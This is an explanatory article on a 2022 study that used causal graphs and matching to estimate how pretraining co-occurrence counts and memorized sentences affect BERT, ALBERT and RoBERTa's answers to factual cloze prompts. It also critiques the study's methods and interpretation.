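# Measuring causal effects of pretraining data statistics on language models' factual predictions

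## What did the study ask, and why were correct answers not enough?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict words from the words around them. After training on an encyclopedia, it can complete many factual sentences correctly, such as "Paris is the capital of" with "France", and around 2019 researchers began to treat this ability as a kind of stored knowledge. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (posted July 2022, revised March 2023), Elazar, Kassner and seven colleagues asked where these completions come from. Given their main example, "Barack Obama was born in ___", a model might use what its training text states about Obama's birth, or it might ignore the word "born" and supply a place name that often appeared near Obama's name. They concluded that simple counts of how often words appear together do influence the predictions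 of the 32 models they examined.

### The models and the test

All 32 are masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) established this method in *BERT*. They used 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words of books, and picked 15% of the word pieces in each passage at random. They replaced 80% of these with a placeholder, swapped 10% for random words and left 10% unchanged. They then trained the network to give high probability to the originals, making about forty passes over the text. BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, while many other models read only from left to right. Any regularity that helps recover a missing word lowers the training error, whether it is a plain statement or two names that often appear together, so the procedure does not single out facts.

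BERT comes in a base size, with 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a large size, with 340 million. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) repeated BERT's training with more careful settings and found that the original was badly undertrained. ALBERT is a variant of BERT that reuses parameters, so it has fewer of them. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained the base size from scratch 25 times, each with different random starting values and a different order of the text. The 2022 study used all 25 of these models, the two original BERTs, four sizes of ALBERT and one RoBERTa. Elazar and colleagues trained the RoBERTa model themselves on Wikipedia and books, because they needed to count words in the training text and the text used for the released RoBERTa is not public.

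Researchers can test such a model for a fact by giving it a sentence with a gap to fill. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard method, a test called LAMA. It starts from fact triples, each made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Each relation in LAMA's main collection has one pattern, a sentence template such as "[X] is the capital of [Y]". Replacing [X] with the subject and hiding the object gives a cloze prompt. The model then ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the gap, and the prompt counts as correct if the right object comes first. The score, precision at one, is the share of correct prompts averaged over relations.

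Petroni and colleagues defined knowing a fact as completing its prompt correctly. By that measure, BERT-large scored 32.3% on LAMA's main collection. A conventional extraction system, given the relevant Wikipedia sentences and generous help in matching names, scored 33.8%. Petroni and colleagues suggested that language models might one day replace knowledge bases extracted from text. But they also reported a baseline that ignores the subject and always gives the relation's most common object in the test data. It scored 22.0%, so a method that can't distinguish one subject from another can reach about two-thirds of BERT's score. For a smaller collection of facts such as birthplaces, they warned that BERT might simply have "learned associations of objects with subjects from co-occurrence patterns".

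The 2022 study took its triples from T-REx. *T-REx* (Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2018) matched 11 million triples from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with the opening passages of Wikipedia articles. LAMA samples up to 1,000 of these triples for each of 41 relations. The study's sentence patterns come from ParaRel, which Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. LAMA has one pattern per relation, while ParaRel has 328 patterns for 38 relations. The patterns within a relation are paraphrases, such as "[X] premiered on [Y]" and "[X] originally aired on [Y]".

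ParaRel also limits the possible answers to objects that occur with the relation, so a model cannot answer "tv" when the correct answer is the name of a network. Even with this easier task, BERT-large gave the same answer to two paraphrases only 61.1% of the time, on average over the relations that allow one right answer. It chose the right object for 48.1% of triples on LAMA's own pattern, but chose it on every paraphrase for only 29.5%, so its other correct answers depended on the wording.

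### Right answers by other routes

In the text that Elazar and colleagues indexed, "Paris" appears in 31,535 sentences with "France" and 3,042 with "Germany". A model that only returned the country most often seen with Paris would answer the capital-city question correctly. It would also complete "Paris is not the capital of" with "France", which is the prediction Elazar and colleagues list for this prompt in one of their worked examples.

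A model can also guess correct answers from names. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, asked BERT for the native language of French-speaking actors. It gave French for Jean Marais, Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi and Albanian for Orane Demazis, which are sensible guesses from the names alone. To measure how much such guesses contributed to BERT's LAMA score, they removed the questions that could be answered from a name. First they deleted triples whose answer is part of the subject, as with "Apple Watch" and "Apple". Then, for relations such as birthplace and native language, they asked BERT which language, city or country each part of a person's name suggests, and deleted the triple if the right answer was among the top three. BERT-base's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. The loss of clues from names is a more likely explanation than the remaining questions being harder, because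 a variant of BERT that received a learned vector for each person or thing in place of its name fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%.

The wording of a prompt can also lead a model to the right answer, whatever the subject. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a second test with LAMA's 41 relations in which each object of a relation is the right answer equally often. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on the new test. Its five most frequent predictions per relation still covered 52% of the prompts, although the five most frequent right answers covered under 8%. The drop alone proves little, since an evenly spread test contains more obscure objects and almost any learner would do worse on those. Stronger evidence came from hiding the subject too, leaving prompts like "___ was born in ___", and comparing BERT's answers with those it gave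 when it had the subject. In more than half of the relations, the two distributions of answers correlated above 0.6. For the relation between people and their places of work, the prompt "x used to work in y" scored 11.01%, while "x was born in y", which asks about a different relation, scored 40.25%.

These results are now old and concern only BERT and its close relatives, but they left a well-defined problem. In *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, Li, Li and colleagues asked whether models rely on effective clues or shortcut patterns, and measured which surrounding words the models depend on when they fill a gap. Elazar and colleagues studied the training text instead.

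### Three hypotheses

A cloze prompt consists of a subject and a pattern, and the answer is an object. The 2022 study tests three ways a model might have learned to associate these parts during training.

Under exact match, the model repeats the object of a sentence that it saw word for word. It uses both the subject and the pattern, but only as a string of words. It ignores the meaning that the string shares with other wordings, so it should struggle with paraphrases. A model that completes "Edmonton is the capital city of" with "Alberta" only because that sentence appeared in Wikipedia would probably fail on "___, which has the capital city Edmonton".

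Under pattern-object co-occurrence, the model gives the object that appeared most often with the pattern, whatever the subject is. In the study's data, the object most often found with "[X] debuted on [Y]" is MTV. That happens to be right for the cartoon *Daria*, but the model would also answer MTV for a programme from another network.

A model that relies on subject-object co-occurrence predicts the object that shares the most sentences with the subject. It doesn't use the pattern, which carries the relation, so it can fail when the relation changes. In the paper's example, the place that appears most often with Obama is Chicago. The model would therefore answer "Chicago" both to "Barack Obama was born in", which is wrong, and to "Barack Obama was married in", which is right, but it would have no better basis for the right answer than for the wrong one.

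The three hypotheses compete on any single prompt, because an answer that depends only on the subject cannot also depend only on the pattern. Across thousands of prompts, though, all three can hold to some degree, and Elazar and colleagues expected different ones to hold for different inputs.

### Why counting is not enough

The obvious check is to count words in the training text and see whether the counts correlate with the answers. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues did this for arithmetic in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), using left-to-right models whose training text is public. They asked GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, to multiply small numbers after seeing two worked examples. Its accuracy was more than 20 points higher on problems that begin with 24 than on problems that begin with 23, and 24 is more common in the training text. The gap between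 the most frequent tenth of first numbers and the least frequent tenth was 77.6 points for multiplication and 16.8 points for addition.

The correlation is striking, but Razeghi and colleagues wrote that they were "not making a causal claim" and that confounders might remain. A confounder is a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. For instance, round numbers such as 10 and 20 are common in print and also easy to multiply, so they could produce part of such a gap even if frequency had no effect.

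The difficulty is worse with facts. Because Paris is the capital of France, the two names appear together in many sentences, and many of those sentences state the fact outright. A model that had learned from those statements would answer "France", and so would a model that had only counted how often the names appear together. In both cases, counts and correct answers would rise together. Distinguishing the two requires comparing cases in which the count differs but the fact does not.

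An intervention could test whether the model answers Chicago because that is the place most often mentioned with Obama. Researchers would edit the training text so that Washington is mentioned with him most often instead, leave the rest unchanged, train a new model from scratch and repeat the prompt. If the answer changed from Chicago to Washington, the co-occurrence count would have caused it. Elazar and colleagues accepted this as the classic way to show causation but judged it "highly impractical" for models of this kind.

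The computing time needed for retraining partly supports their position. Each training run took Devlin and colleagues four days, on 16 specialised chips for BERT-base and 64 for BERT-large. Sellam and colleagues estimated that each of their 25 runs took about 1,728 chip-hours. Two runs on identical text can also differ by chance, so a fair comparison needs several models for every altered corpus. The ParaRel data contain 26,813 triples, so editing one pair of names at a time is not feasible. However, a single corpus could include many edits, and there was a precedent for retraining. Elazar and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Wei and colleagues retrained models on text with controlled word frequencies to study grammatical agreement. For exact match, Elazar and colleagues said later work could check their results by retraining models. They left the models unchanged and estimated the effects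 from existing text and predictions, using a causal graph, a diagram of which variables are assumed to affect which.

### When an educated guess is reasonable

Relying on associations is sometimes reasonable. If a model's training text never mentions where the physicist Enrico Fermi was born, the model can at best guess, and his Italian name makes Rome a good guess. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that an effect of co-occurrence on facts missing from the training text does not rule out that the model has robust knowledge of the facts that are there.

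They do not think the excuse applies to their own test. The triples come from a knowledge base tied to Wikipedia, and the models were trained on Wikipedia, so each fact should have appeared in training in some form. In their view, a model that relies on counts for such a fact has failed to generalise from its training data.

This answers only part of the objection. A fact can appear in the training text without leaving a usable trace in the model, and the authors acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the models may not have retained every fact. In their 2021 data, BERT-large did not produce the right object with any of ParaRel's patterns for about a third of the triples, which suggests that many facts leave no usable trace. For those triples, the model may be no better placed to answer than it is for Fermi's birthplace. The argument also does not cover prompts like "Paris is not the capital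 of", which the study includes on purpose and which express no fact in the knowledge base. If word counts affected predictions in these cases, the effect would be real, but it would show what a model does when it has no better information to use, which is a milder failing than ignoring a fact it had learned.

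## How can the effect of training data be estimated without retraining?

Estimating an effect from existing data requires assumptions about how those data were produced. Elazar and colleagues expressed their assumptions as a causal graph and used it to decide which variables to hold constant. They then compared predictions across cases that differ in the word statistic of interest.

### The causal graph

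The graph begins with a subject, a relation and an object. Elazar and colleagues drew no arrows between these three, and a missing arrow means they assumed no direct influence. An arrow runs from the relation to the patterns that express it. The subject, relation and object together determine whether the triple is true, as (Paris, capital of, France) is and (Paris, capital of, Germany) is not.

The triples determine how often each subject and object appear together, on the reasoning that two names occur in the same sentences because the things they name are involved in the same events in the world. These counts determine the subject's top object, the one that appears with it most often. Each pattern likewise has its own object counts and top object.

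In the graph, the pattern, the truth of the triple and the subject-object count have arrows to the utterance, the paper's term for a pattern with both gaps filled, such as "Paris is the capital of France". Utterances make up the dataset, which shapes the trained model. The pattern and the triple also produce the cloze prompt used for testing, and the prompt and the model together produce a prediction. The graph ends in three yes/no outcomes, one for each hypothesis, which record whether the prediction equals the object of the utterance, the pattern's top object or the subject's top object.

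In the graph, the subject-object counts come before the text, although the researchers had to calculate them from the finished text. The arrows make sense only if a count stands for how closely two things are connected in the world, which then affects what people write about them.

Elazar and colleagues reasoned through several versions of the graph until they agreed on one. Pearl explains in *Causal inference in statistics* that data cannot test a causal assumption in isolation. But a set of assumptions often implies that certain variables should be unrelated, and data can contradict that.

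### The do-operator and the backdoor adjustment

The graph matters because observing a variable differs from setting it. P(Y | X = 1) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happens to equal 1. P(Y | do(X = 1)) is the probability of Y if someone set X to 1 in every case, regardless of what normally determines X. For a language model, "do" means changing the training text and training again. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) later did this for a portion of a model's training.

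Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, show how much the two quantities can differ, using data on 700 patients, half of whom took a drug. Among men, 93% recovered with the drug and 87% without it. Among women, 73% recovered with it and 69% without it. The drug helped both groups. But only 87 of the 357 men took it, compared with 263 of the 343 women, and women recovered less often with or without it. In the pooled data, about 78% of those who took the drug recovered, compared with about 83% of those who did not, so the drug appears harmful.

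The remedy is to compare within each sex and then average, using the share of men and women among all the patients. That gives a recovery rate of 83.2% if everyone took the drug and 78.2% if nobody did, a benefit of 5 points. The general formula is:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σz P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

Here Z stands for the confounders and z for one combination of their values. The formula weights the rate of Y at each z by how common that z is among all cases, then adds up the results.

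This works only for a suitable choice of Z. Under the backdoor criterion, Z must contain nothing that X affects, and it must block every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X. These backdoor paths can make X and Y associated even if X has no effect on Y, like the path from drug-taking back to sex and on to recovery. If the graph is right and Z blocks these paths, the remaining association is what Pearl calls "purely causative".

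Elazar and colleagues applied the criterion to their graph and obtained a formula for each hypothesis. In the versions below, "match" means the model's prediction agrees with the object in question.

For exact match, the supposed cause is that the utterance appeared in the training text:

P(match | do(utterance)) = Σ P(match | utterance, pattern, truth, count) × P(pattern, truth, count)

The sum is over patterns, whether the triple is true, and levels of the subject-object count, all of which have arrows into the utterance in the causal graph. For example, a common pattern is more likely to appear in the text with any given pair of names, and may also be easier for the model to complete.

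For pattern-object co-occurrence, the supposed cause is that the object is the pattern's top object:

P(match | do(pattern's top object)) = Σ P(match | pattern's top object, utterance) × P(utterance)

The sum has one term for utterances that appeared in the training text and another for those that did not. Without this adjustment, memorisation of the sentence "Daria debuted on MTV" would add to the apparent effect of how often MTV generally appears with "debuted on".

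For subject-object co-occurrence, the supposed cause is that the object is the subject's top object:

P(match | do(subject's top object)) = Σ P(match | subject's top object, count) × P(count)

This sum runs over levels of the subject-object count. It estimates the effect of an object ranking first among a subject's objects, given roughly how many sentences the subject and object share. This is narrower than "the effect of co-occurrence" suggests.

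The pattern-object formula seems to leave a confounding path open. In the graph as the paper describes it, the pattern affects both its own top object and the cloze prompt, and the prompt affects the prediction. Adjusting for the utterance does not block that path. Elazar and colleagues' pairing of cases mostly controls for this confounding instead, because both cases in a pair use the same prompt.

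### Counting words in the training text

The formulas need counts from the models' training text. Elazar and colleagues indexed English Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of books, and queried both with the search engine SPIKE. Shlain, Taub-Tabib and colleagues designed SPIKE to search text by grammatical structure (*Syntactic Search by Example*, 2020). A user types an example sentence, such as "Paul was a founder of Microsoft", and marks the words that matter. SPIKE returns sentences in which other people have the same grammatical relation to other organisations. Because it searches an index, it does not reread the whole corpus for each query.

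Elazar and colleagues used the index to check whether each utterance appeared in the text, and counted a sentence that differed by even a comma as a different utterance. For subject-object co-occurrence, they counted the sentences that contain both names. For pattern-object co-occurrence, they removed the subjects from the utterances they had found and counted how often each combination of pattern and object remained.

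The subject-object counts range from zero to tens of thousands, and few pairs share exactly the same count. Elazar and colleagues therefore sorted the counts into five bins: 0 to 1, 2 to 10, 11 to 100, 101 to 1,000, and above 1,000. They expected the order of magnitude to matter more than the exact number. Binning also makes the comparison feasible, since the formula requires both top objects and other objects at the same count level. However, two objects in one bin can still have quite different counts.

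### Choosing which cases to compare

A case here is a combination of subject, object, relation and pattern, just as a case in a medical study is a patient. The number of possible cases is enormous, but most are uninformative. For example, a model asked where Barack Obama was born will not answer "math", so there is no use in testing that pair. Elazar and colleagues excluded such cases by considering only the objects that occur with a given relation in the knowledge base, a rule they call type preservation. They restricted the model's answers in the same way, as in their earlier work on ParaRel.

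They then used matching. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, defines it broadly as any method that makes cases with and without the supposed cause similar in their other measured characteristics. Matching is used to estimate what would have happened to the same case without the cause, which nobody can observe. Good matches can be hard to find. Stuart cites a 1947 study that started with 671 treated and 523 untreated people and found only 23 pairs that agreed on six characteristics. Elazar and colleagues had an easier task in one respect, because they could build the comparison case by changing the object or the pattern.

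The exact-match analysis combines every true triple with every paraphrase of its relation. It keeps the resulting sentences that appear in the training text and matches each with a sentence that expresses the same triple through another paraphrase but does not appear there. For example, "Edmonton is the capital city of Alberta" appears in the text, while "Alberta, which has the capital city Edmonton" does not. The model answers "Alberta" to both prompts, so this pair provides no evidence that it depends on the memorised sentence.

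For pattern-object co-occurrence, they combined every subject of a relation with every object, including false pairs such as Ankara and Serbia. They kept the cases containing the object that appears most often with the pattern, and matched each with a case that has the same subject and pattern but the next most frequent object. They dropped objects that appeared with the pattern five times or fewer. For "Daria debuted on", they compared MTV with the BBC.

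For subject-object co-occurrence, they again combined all subjects and objects of a relation. They kept the cases that contain the object that co-occurs most often with the subject, and matched each to a case with the same subject and pattern but the second most frequent object.

Testing this last hypothesis also requires prompts about a different relation, because paraphrases of one relation cannot show whether the model ignores the pattern. Borrowing patterns from other relations would not work well either. The right answer might not change, since many people were born and worked in the same country, and if the new pattern calls for a different type of answer, the model will usually give that type.

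One of the researchers therefore wrote 194 anti-patterns for 35 relations, and another checked them. For "[X] is located in [Y]", one anti-pattern is "[X] was constructed outside of [Y]". For "[X] plays [Y] music", one is "[X] never listens to [Y] music". These still call for a place or a genre, but the answer should usually differ from the original pattern's. An anti-pattern can still share its answer with the original. "[X] invented the field of [Y]" is an anti-pattern for "[X] works in the field of [Y]", but anyone who invented a field presumably also worked in it. Other anti-patterns have many true completions. For example, Paris is not the capital of any country except France.

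### A worked example

The paper prints eight rows from its data for the subject-object hypothesis, enough to run the whole calculation. The "Sentences" column gives the number of sentences that contain both subject and object.

| Subject | Object | Pattern | Sentences | Bin | Top object? | Prediction | Match as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safari | Apple | [X] is a product of [Y] | 269 | 101–1,000 | yes | Apple | yes |
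| Safari | Google | [X] is a product of [Y] | 256 | 101–1,000 | no | Apple | no |
| Safari | Apple | [X] was sold to [Y] | 269 | 101–1,000 | yes | Boeing | no |
| Safari | Google | [X] was sold to [Y] | 256 | 101–1,000 | no | Boeing | no |
| Paris | France | [X], the capital of [Y] | 31,535 | above 1,000 | yes | France | no |
| Paris | Germany | [X], the capital of [Y] | 3,042 | above 1,000 | no | France | no |
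| Paris | France | [X] is not the capital of [Y] | 31,535 | above 1,000 | yes | France | yes |
| Paris | Germany | [X] is not the capital of [Y] | 3,042 | above 1,000 | no | France | no |

In the fifth row, the prediction and the object are both France, but the table from Elazar and colleagues mistakenly marks the outcome as False. The calculation below treats it as a match, following their definition.

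All four Safari rows fall in the bin from 101 to 1,000. Of the two with the top object, Apple, one is a match, a rate of 50%. Neither of the two Google rows is a match, a rate of 0%. All four Paris rows fall in the bin above 1,000, where both France rows match (100%) and neither Germany row does (0%). Each bin holds half of the rows, so each gets a weight of 0.5:

- with the top object: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 100% = 75%
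- with the runner-up: 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 0% = 0%

The average treatment effect is the difference, 75 percentage points. If the fifth row is used as printed, the France rate falls to 50% and the effect falls to 50 points. Elazar and colleagues chose these rows to illustrate the data, so neither figure is an estimate for any model.

This works only if the outcome is defined precisely. In describing the graph, the paper defines a match as a prediction equal to the subject's top object. Under that definition, the sixth row of the table would also be a match, because the model answered France, and the two rows of every pair would cancel out. The later description of the data instead compares the prediction with the object in the same row, and this definition does yield an effect.

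Before adjustment, the effect is the share of prompts the model answers with the top object minus the share it answers with the runner-up, because the two rows of a pair share one prompt and the model answers each prompt only once. Any other answer, such as Boeing, adds to neither share. In the table, the model gives the top object for three of the four prompts and the runner-up for none, so the effect is again 75 points.

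The adjustment changes nothing in this case because both members of each pair fall in the same bin. If a top object appeared with its subject in 150 sentences and the runner-up in 60, they would fall in different bins, and the formula would compare each with objects from other prompts. The pattern-object pairs also share a prompt, so the same interpretation applies to them, with the utterance taking the place of the bins. This interpretation does not apply to exact match, where the two cases in a pair use different patterns and the model answers once for each.

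Under this reading, a weakness of the ordinary patterns is that the answer "France" to "Paris, the capital of" counts towards the effect even if the model knows the capital. The anti-pattern rows are more informative. "France" after "Paris is not the capital of" suggests that the model disregarded part of the prompt, while "Boeing" after "Safari was sold to" shows that changing the pattern can make the model give an answer other than the top object. The effect would be 50 points on the two anti-patterns alone and 100 on the two ordinary patterns.

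The paper contains a second slip, in the formula for the average treatment effect. The formula is printed as E(Y | do(X = 0)) − E(Y | do(X = 1)), the average outcome without the cause minus the average with it, which would give −75 in the worked example. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell subtract in the opposite order, and Elazar and colleagues must have done so too, since they assign a score of 100 to a predictor that always gives the top object.

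### Using saved versions of a model instead

Another way to avoid retraining is to compare versions of a model saved during training. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used Pythia, a family of models with many such versions, to estimate how much training on a passage improves a model's ability to predict it. They measured how much a model's score on a batch of text changed between just before it trained on that batch and a later point, then subtracted the change over the same period on text it never trained on. If the score rose by 5 points on the batch and by 3 on the unseen text, the estimated effect of training on the batch would be 2 points.

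This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that both sets of text would have followed the same trend if the model had trained on neither. The assumption is fairly safe when developers shuffle their text at random, because chance then determines which passages the model trains on and when. No similar randomization determines which country shares the most sentences with Paris. The method of Lesci and colleagues also measures what a model retains from particular passages, which is closer to exact match than to co-occurrence, since a co-occurrence count builds up over thousands of sentences spread through the whole corpus.

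## How strongly did the three statistics affect the models' answers?

Subject-object co-occurrence had the largest effect in every BERT and ALBERT model, and exact match usually had the smallest. The table gives the average treatment effects, in percentage points, that Elazar and colleagues estimated for their 32 models. A predictor that always followed the statistic would have an effect of 100.

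| Model | Subject-object | Pattern-object | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 18.54 | 12.42 | 2.95 |
| BERT-large | 19.81 | 9.27 | 4.14 |
| MultiBERTs (25 models) | 17.83 ± 0.58 | 9.12 ± 1.16 | 3.73 ± 1.18 |
| ALBERT-base | 14.51 | 3.10 | 5.38 |
| ALBERT-large | 13.95 | 8.15 | 6.32 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 15.18 | 6.69 | 4.24 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 16.52 | 6.47 | 4.89 |
| RoBERTa-base (retrained) | 5.83 | 16.62 | 5.39 |

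The MultiBERTs row gives the mean and standard deviation over the 25 models. The paper's text swaps the exact-match and pattern-object means relative to its table, but the table's order fits the results for the other BERT models.

Sellam and colleagues released the 25 MultiBERTs so that researchers could distinguish the quirks of one training run from the results of the training procedure. The subject-object effect varies by only about half a point from run to run, so it is not a quirk of one run. The pattern-object effect is less stable. The original BERT-base scores 12.42, nearly three standard deviations above the MultiBERTs' mean, so a researcher who had only that model would have overestimated the effect by about a third. Chance may not fully explain the difference, because Sellam and colleagues trained the MultiBERTs on a newer version of the text and with slightly different settings.

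The repeated runs can't show that the effect is causal. All 25 models learned from the same text, so an unmeasured confounder in that text would bias every run in the same direction. The standard deviations also leave out uncertainty from the choice of facts and patterns. Sellam and colleagues proposed a method that resamples both the runs and the test cases, but Elazar and colleagues report only the variation between runs.

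Model size made no consistent difference among the four ALBERTs. BERT-large had a slightly higher subject-object effect than BERT-base and a lower pattern-object effect, but with one model of each size, these differences are hard to distinguish from variation between runs.

The small exact-match effects mean the models were only slightly more likely to give the right object after a sentence they had seen than after an unseen paraphrase. The strict definition of a match may have lowered these estimates, since a model could easily have memorised a near copy of a sentence that counted as unseen. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a looser definition might reveal stronger effects.

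### RoBERTa's reversal

RoBERTa has the largest pattern-object effect in the table and the smallest subject-object effect. Elazar and colleagues trained it on the same sources as BERT, so a difference in text is probably not the cause. They suggest the cause may be that RoBERTa was not trained on a sentence-pair task. All three models were trained to fill gaps in text, but BERT was also trained to predict whether one passage follows another, and ALBERT to predict whether two passages are in the right order.

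This explanation is plausible for BERT, because names that often appear together help show whether two passages belong together, so the task could strengthen such associations. It is less convincing for ALBERT, whose task is to judge the order of two passages. The passages contain the same names in either order, yet ALBERT's subject-object effects are between 13.95 and 16.52.

RoBERTa also differs from BERT in other ways. BERT's developers fixed the gaps before training, whereas Liu and colleagues drew new gaps each time RoBERTa received a passage. *The Diminishing Returns of Masked Language Models to Science* (2022) also lists a different method of splitting words into pieces and a vocabulary 67% larger, among other differences. The vocabulary may affect factual answers. In *CoLAKE* (2020), BERT-base scored 32.5% on LAMA's main collection and the released RoBERTa-base 24.7%, and the researchers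 conjectured that RoBERTa's vocabulary was the main reason. Although this result concerns accuracy rather than reliance on word counts, it makes the vocabulary a rival explanation.

Elazar and colleagues did not train RoBERTa with a sentence-pair task or BERT without one, so they could not isolate the cause. They also trained RoBERTa only once. Still, its subject-object effect is 12 points below the MultiBERTs' mean, about twenty times their standard deviation. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance unless RoBERTa varies far more between runs than BERT does.

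### Changes during training

Elazar and colleagues saved and published 84 versions of RoBERTa, one from before training and one from after each of 83 passes over the text, and estimated the three effects for each version. According to Hugging Face's *RoBERTa, Intermediate Checkpoint*, training lasted almost 100,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original RoBERTa. The final model still scored 89.6 on a reading-comprehension test after further training for that task, slightly above BERT-base's 88.5, so it was not obviously undertrained.

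The two co-occurrence effects levelled off after about 20 passes. (The paper's text has "utterance" instead of pattern-object here, but this must be a slip, because the exact-match effect was still changing.) The exact-match effect stayed around zero for the first 30 passes and then rose slowly to 5.39. Elazar and colleagues attribute the rise to overfitting, since the model's fit to its training text also kept improving. The exact-match figure for RoBERTa therefore depends on when they stopped training.

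Accuracy on LAMA fluctuated around 22% throughout, with outliers above 30% and below 10%. As the models memorized more exact sentences, their factual accuracy did not clearly improve. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, also found a frequency heuristic early in training, but theirs faded as models learned the correct method, though it never fully disappeared.

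### Differences between relations

The averages hide very large differences between relations. These are the weakest and strongest effects, averaged over the MultiBERTs:

| Statistic | Weakest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | continent (−0.57), developer (−0.22), original language of a show (0.00) | religion (42.00), genre (30.89), member of (20.46) |
| Pattern-object | part of (0.00), country of citizenship (0.02), field of work (0.28) | member of (50.34), genre (50.31), original language of a show (27.01) |
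| Subject-object | occupation (0.01), place of birth (1.93), field of work (1.96) | manufacturer (57.73), capital of (57.64), continent (50.78) |

Place of birth, the relation in the paper's main example about Obama and Chicago, has one of the weakest subject-object effects. On average, the MultiBERTs gave the place most often mentioned with a person barely more often than the place mentioned second most often. The effects can also differ widely within a relation. Capital-of has a subject-object effect of 57.64 but a pattern-object effect of only 0.41.

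Elazar and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the weak effects. The models may not have retained the facts, they may have used a rule that the study did not examine, or they may have learned the facts in a way that generalises. The paper does not test these explanations against each other. Accuracy for each relation would help distinguish the first from the third, because a model that had learned the facts should answer correctly, while one that had not retained them should often be wrong.

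The strong effects are also ambiguous. For capitals and manufacturers, the top object is probably often the right answer, so a model that had learned the facts would give it too.

### The controls

Elazar and colleagues also ran their analysis on untrained models, which have random weights. For subject-object co-occurrence, the scores stayed between −0.12 and 0.48, far below those of the trained models. The pattern-object scores were noisier, ranging from −3.52 to 3.58, with a standard deviation of 2.22 across the untrained MultiBERTs. ALBERT-base's pattern-object effect of 3.10 falls within that range, so it is weak evidence of any effect. Testing untrained models can reveal bias in how the researchers built the comparison, but not confounding in the training text.

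A second control is an oracle that always gives the right answer from the knowledge base. It scored 1.62 on exact match, 0 on pattern-object and 0.23 on subject-object co-occurrence. Elazar and colleagues attribute these low scores to their experimental design, but do not show how the design produces them.

The 0.23 is puzzling. Before adjustment, the subject-object effect is the share of prompts answered with the top object minus the share answered with the runner-up. An oracle answers "Paris, the capital of" with "France", the top object, which should raise its score. It would score near zero overall only if it gave the runner-up about as often as the top object.

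Other evidence suggests that the top object is right much more often than that. In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) tested a rule that picks the object found most often with the subject. When they limited the choices to objects of the same relation, as the 2022 study did, the rule picked the right object for about 60% of LAMA's facts. The runner-up could then be right for at most about 40%, so an oracle should score at least 20 points on ordinary patterns. This is only a rough guide, because Kang and Choi counted shared documents in a different text collection.

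The anti-patterns could lower the oracle's score because they ask about other relations, for which the knowledge base has no answers. But with 194 anti-patterns and 328 ordinary patterns, the oracle would still score more than 12 points if each pattern had equally many prompts and it never matched on the anti-patterns. Another possibility is that the study did not count correct answers as matches. The misprinted Paris row in the paper's sample data would fit this explanation, but the Safari row does not, because "Apple" is both correct and a match there.

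The answer to this puzzle affects how to interpret the main result. If a perfectly informed model really scores near zero, knowledge of the facts cannot explain BERT-base's 18.54 points, but if such a model should score 12 points or more, knowledge could explain much of the effect.

### What the 18.54 points mean

The 18.54 points are a difference between two shares, so they don't support Elazar and colleagues' interpretation that this percentage of BERT-base's answers "will be based on the most co-occurring object". Leaving the adjustment aside, a model would score 18.54 if it gave the top object for 18.54% of prompts and never gave the runner-up, but also if it gave the top object for 50% and the runner-up for 31.46%.

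After adjustment, BERT-base favoured the top object over the runner-up by 18.54 percentage points. The share of predictions that depend on counts could be lower than this, because some top-object answers may come from knowledge, or it could be much higher. Suppose a model always answered "Apple" or "Google" for Safari, in proportion to the number of sentences in which each appears with Safari (269 and 256). It would answer "Apple" about 51% of the time and "Google" about 49%, an effect of roughly 2.5 points, even though every answer would depend on the counts.

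### Shortcut or knowledge?

A model's preference for the top object is a shortcut if it persists when the relation changes, and it may reflect knowledge if the model gives that object only where it is right. The anti-patterns could help separate these cases, but the headline estimates pool anti-patterns and ordinary patterns.

Errors are also informative, because a wrong answer cannot come from knowing the fact. Kang and Choi examined the errors of the left-to-right model GPT-J. In 38% of them, the model's answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. For example, GPT-J answered that Google owns Bell Labs. Google appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, while the right answer, Nokia, appears with it in 1,744. The proportion of such errors rose from 15% when the right answer appeared in more than half of the subject's documents to 95% when it appeared in almost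 none.

Part of that rise is arithmetic, because if the right answer hardly ever appears with the subject, many wrong answers will have higher counts, even if the model picks them for other reasons. Kang and Choi give no rate for randomly chosen wrong answers. But they report that for the rarest facts, the objects GPT-J chose appeared in 26% of the subject's documents on average, compared with 1% for the right objects. This suggests that the model favours objects that often appear with the subject. In the other 62% of errors, the chosen object did not appear with the subject more often than the right one, so this preference explains only some of the model's mistakes.

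Correct answers are harder to interpret. Kang and Choi chose their count partly because a text that mentions both the subject and the object of a fact often states the fact. *LMEnt* (2025) found that the number of passages containing both the subject and the answer tracked models' accuracy more closely than the subject's popularity did. That could be because models rely on associations, or because they learn a fact better when they read it more often. But Kang and Choi also found that facts with low counts in the original training text remained harder to recall even after they trained the models on those facts, which is difficult to explain by exposure alone.

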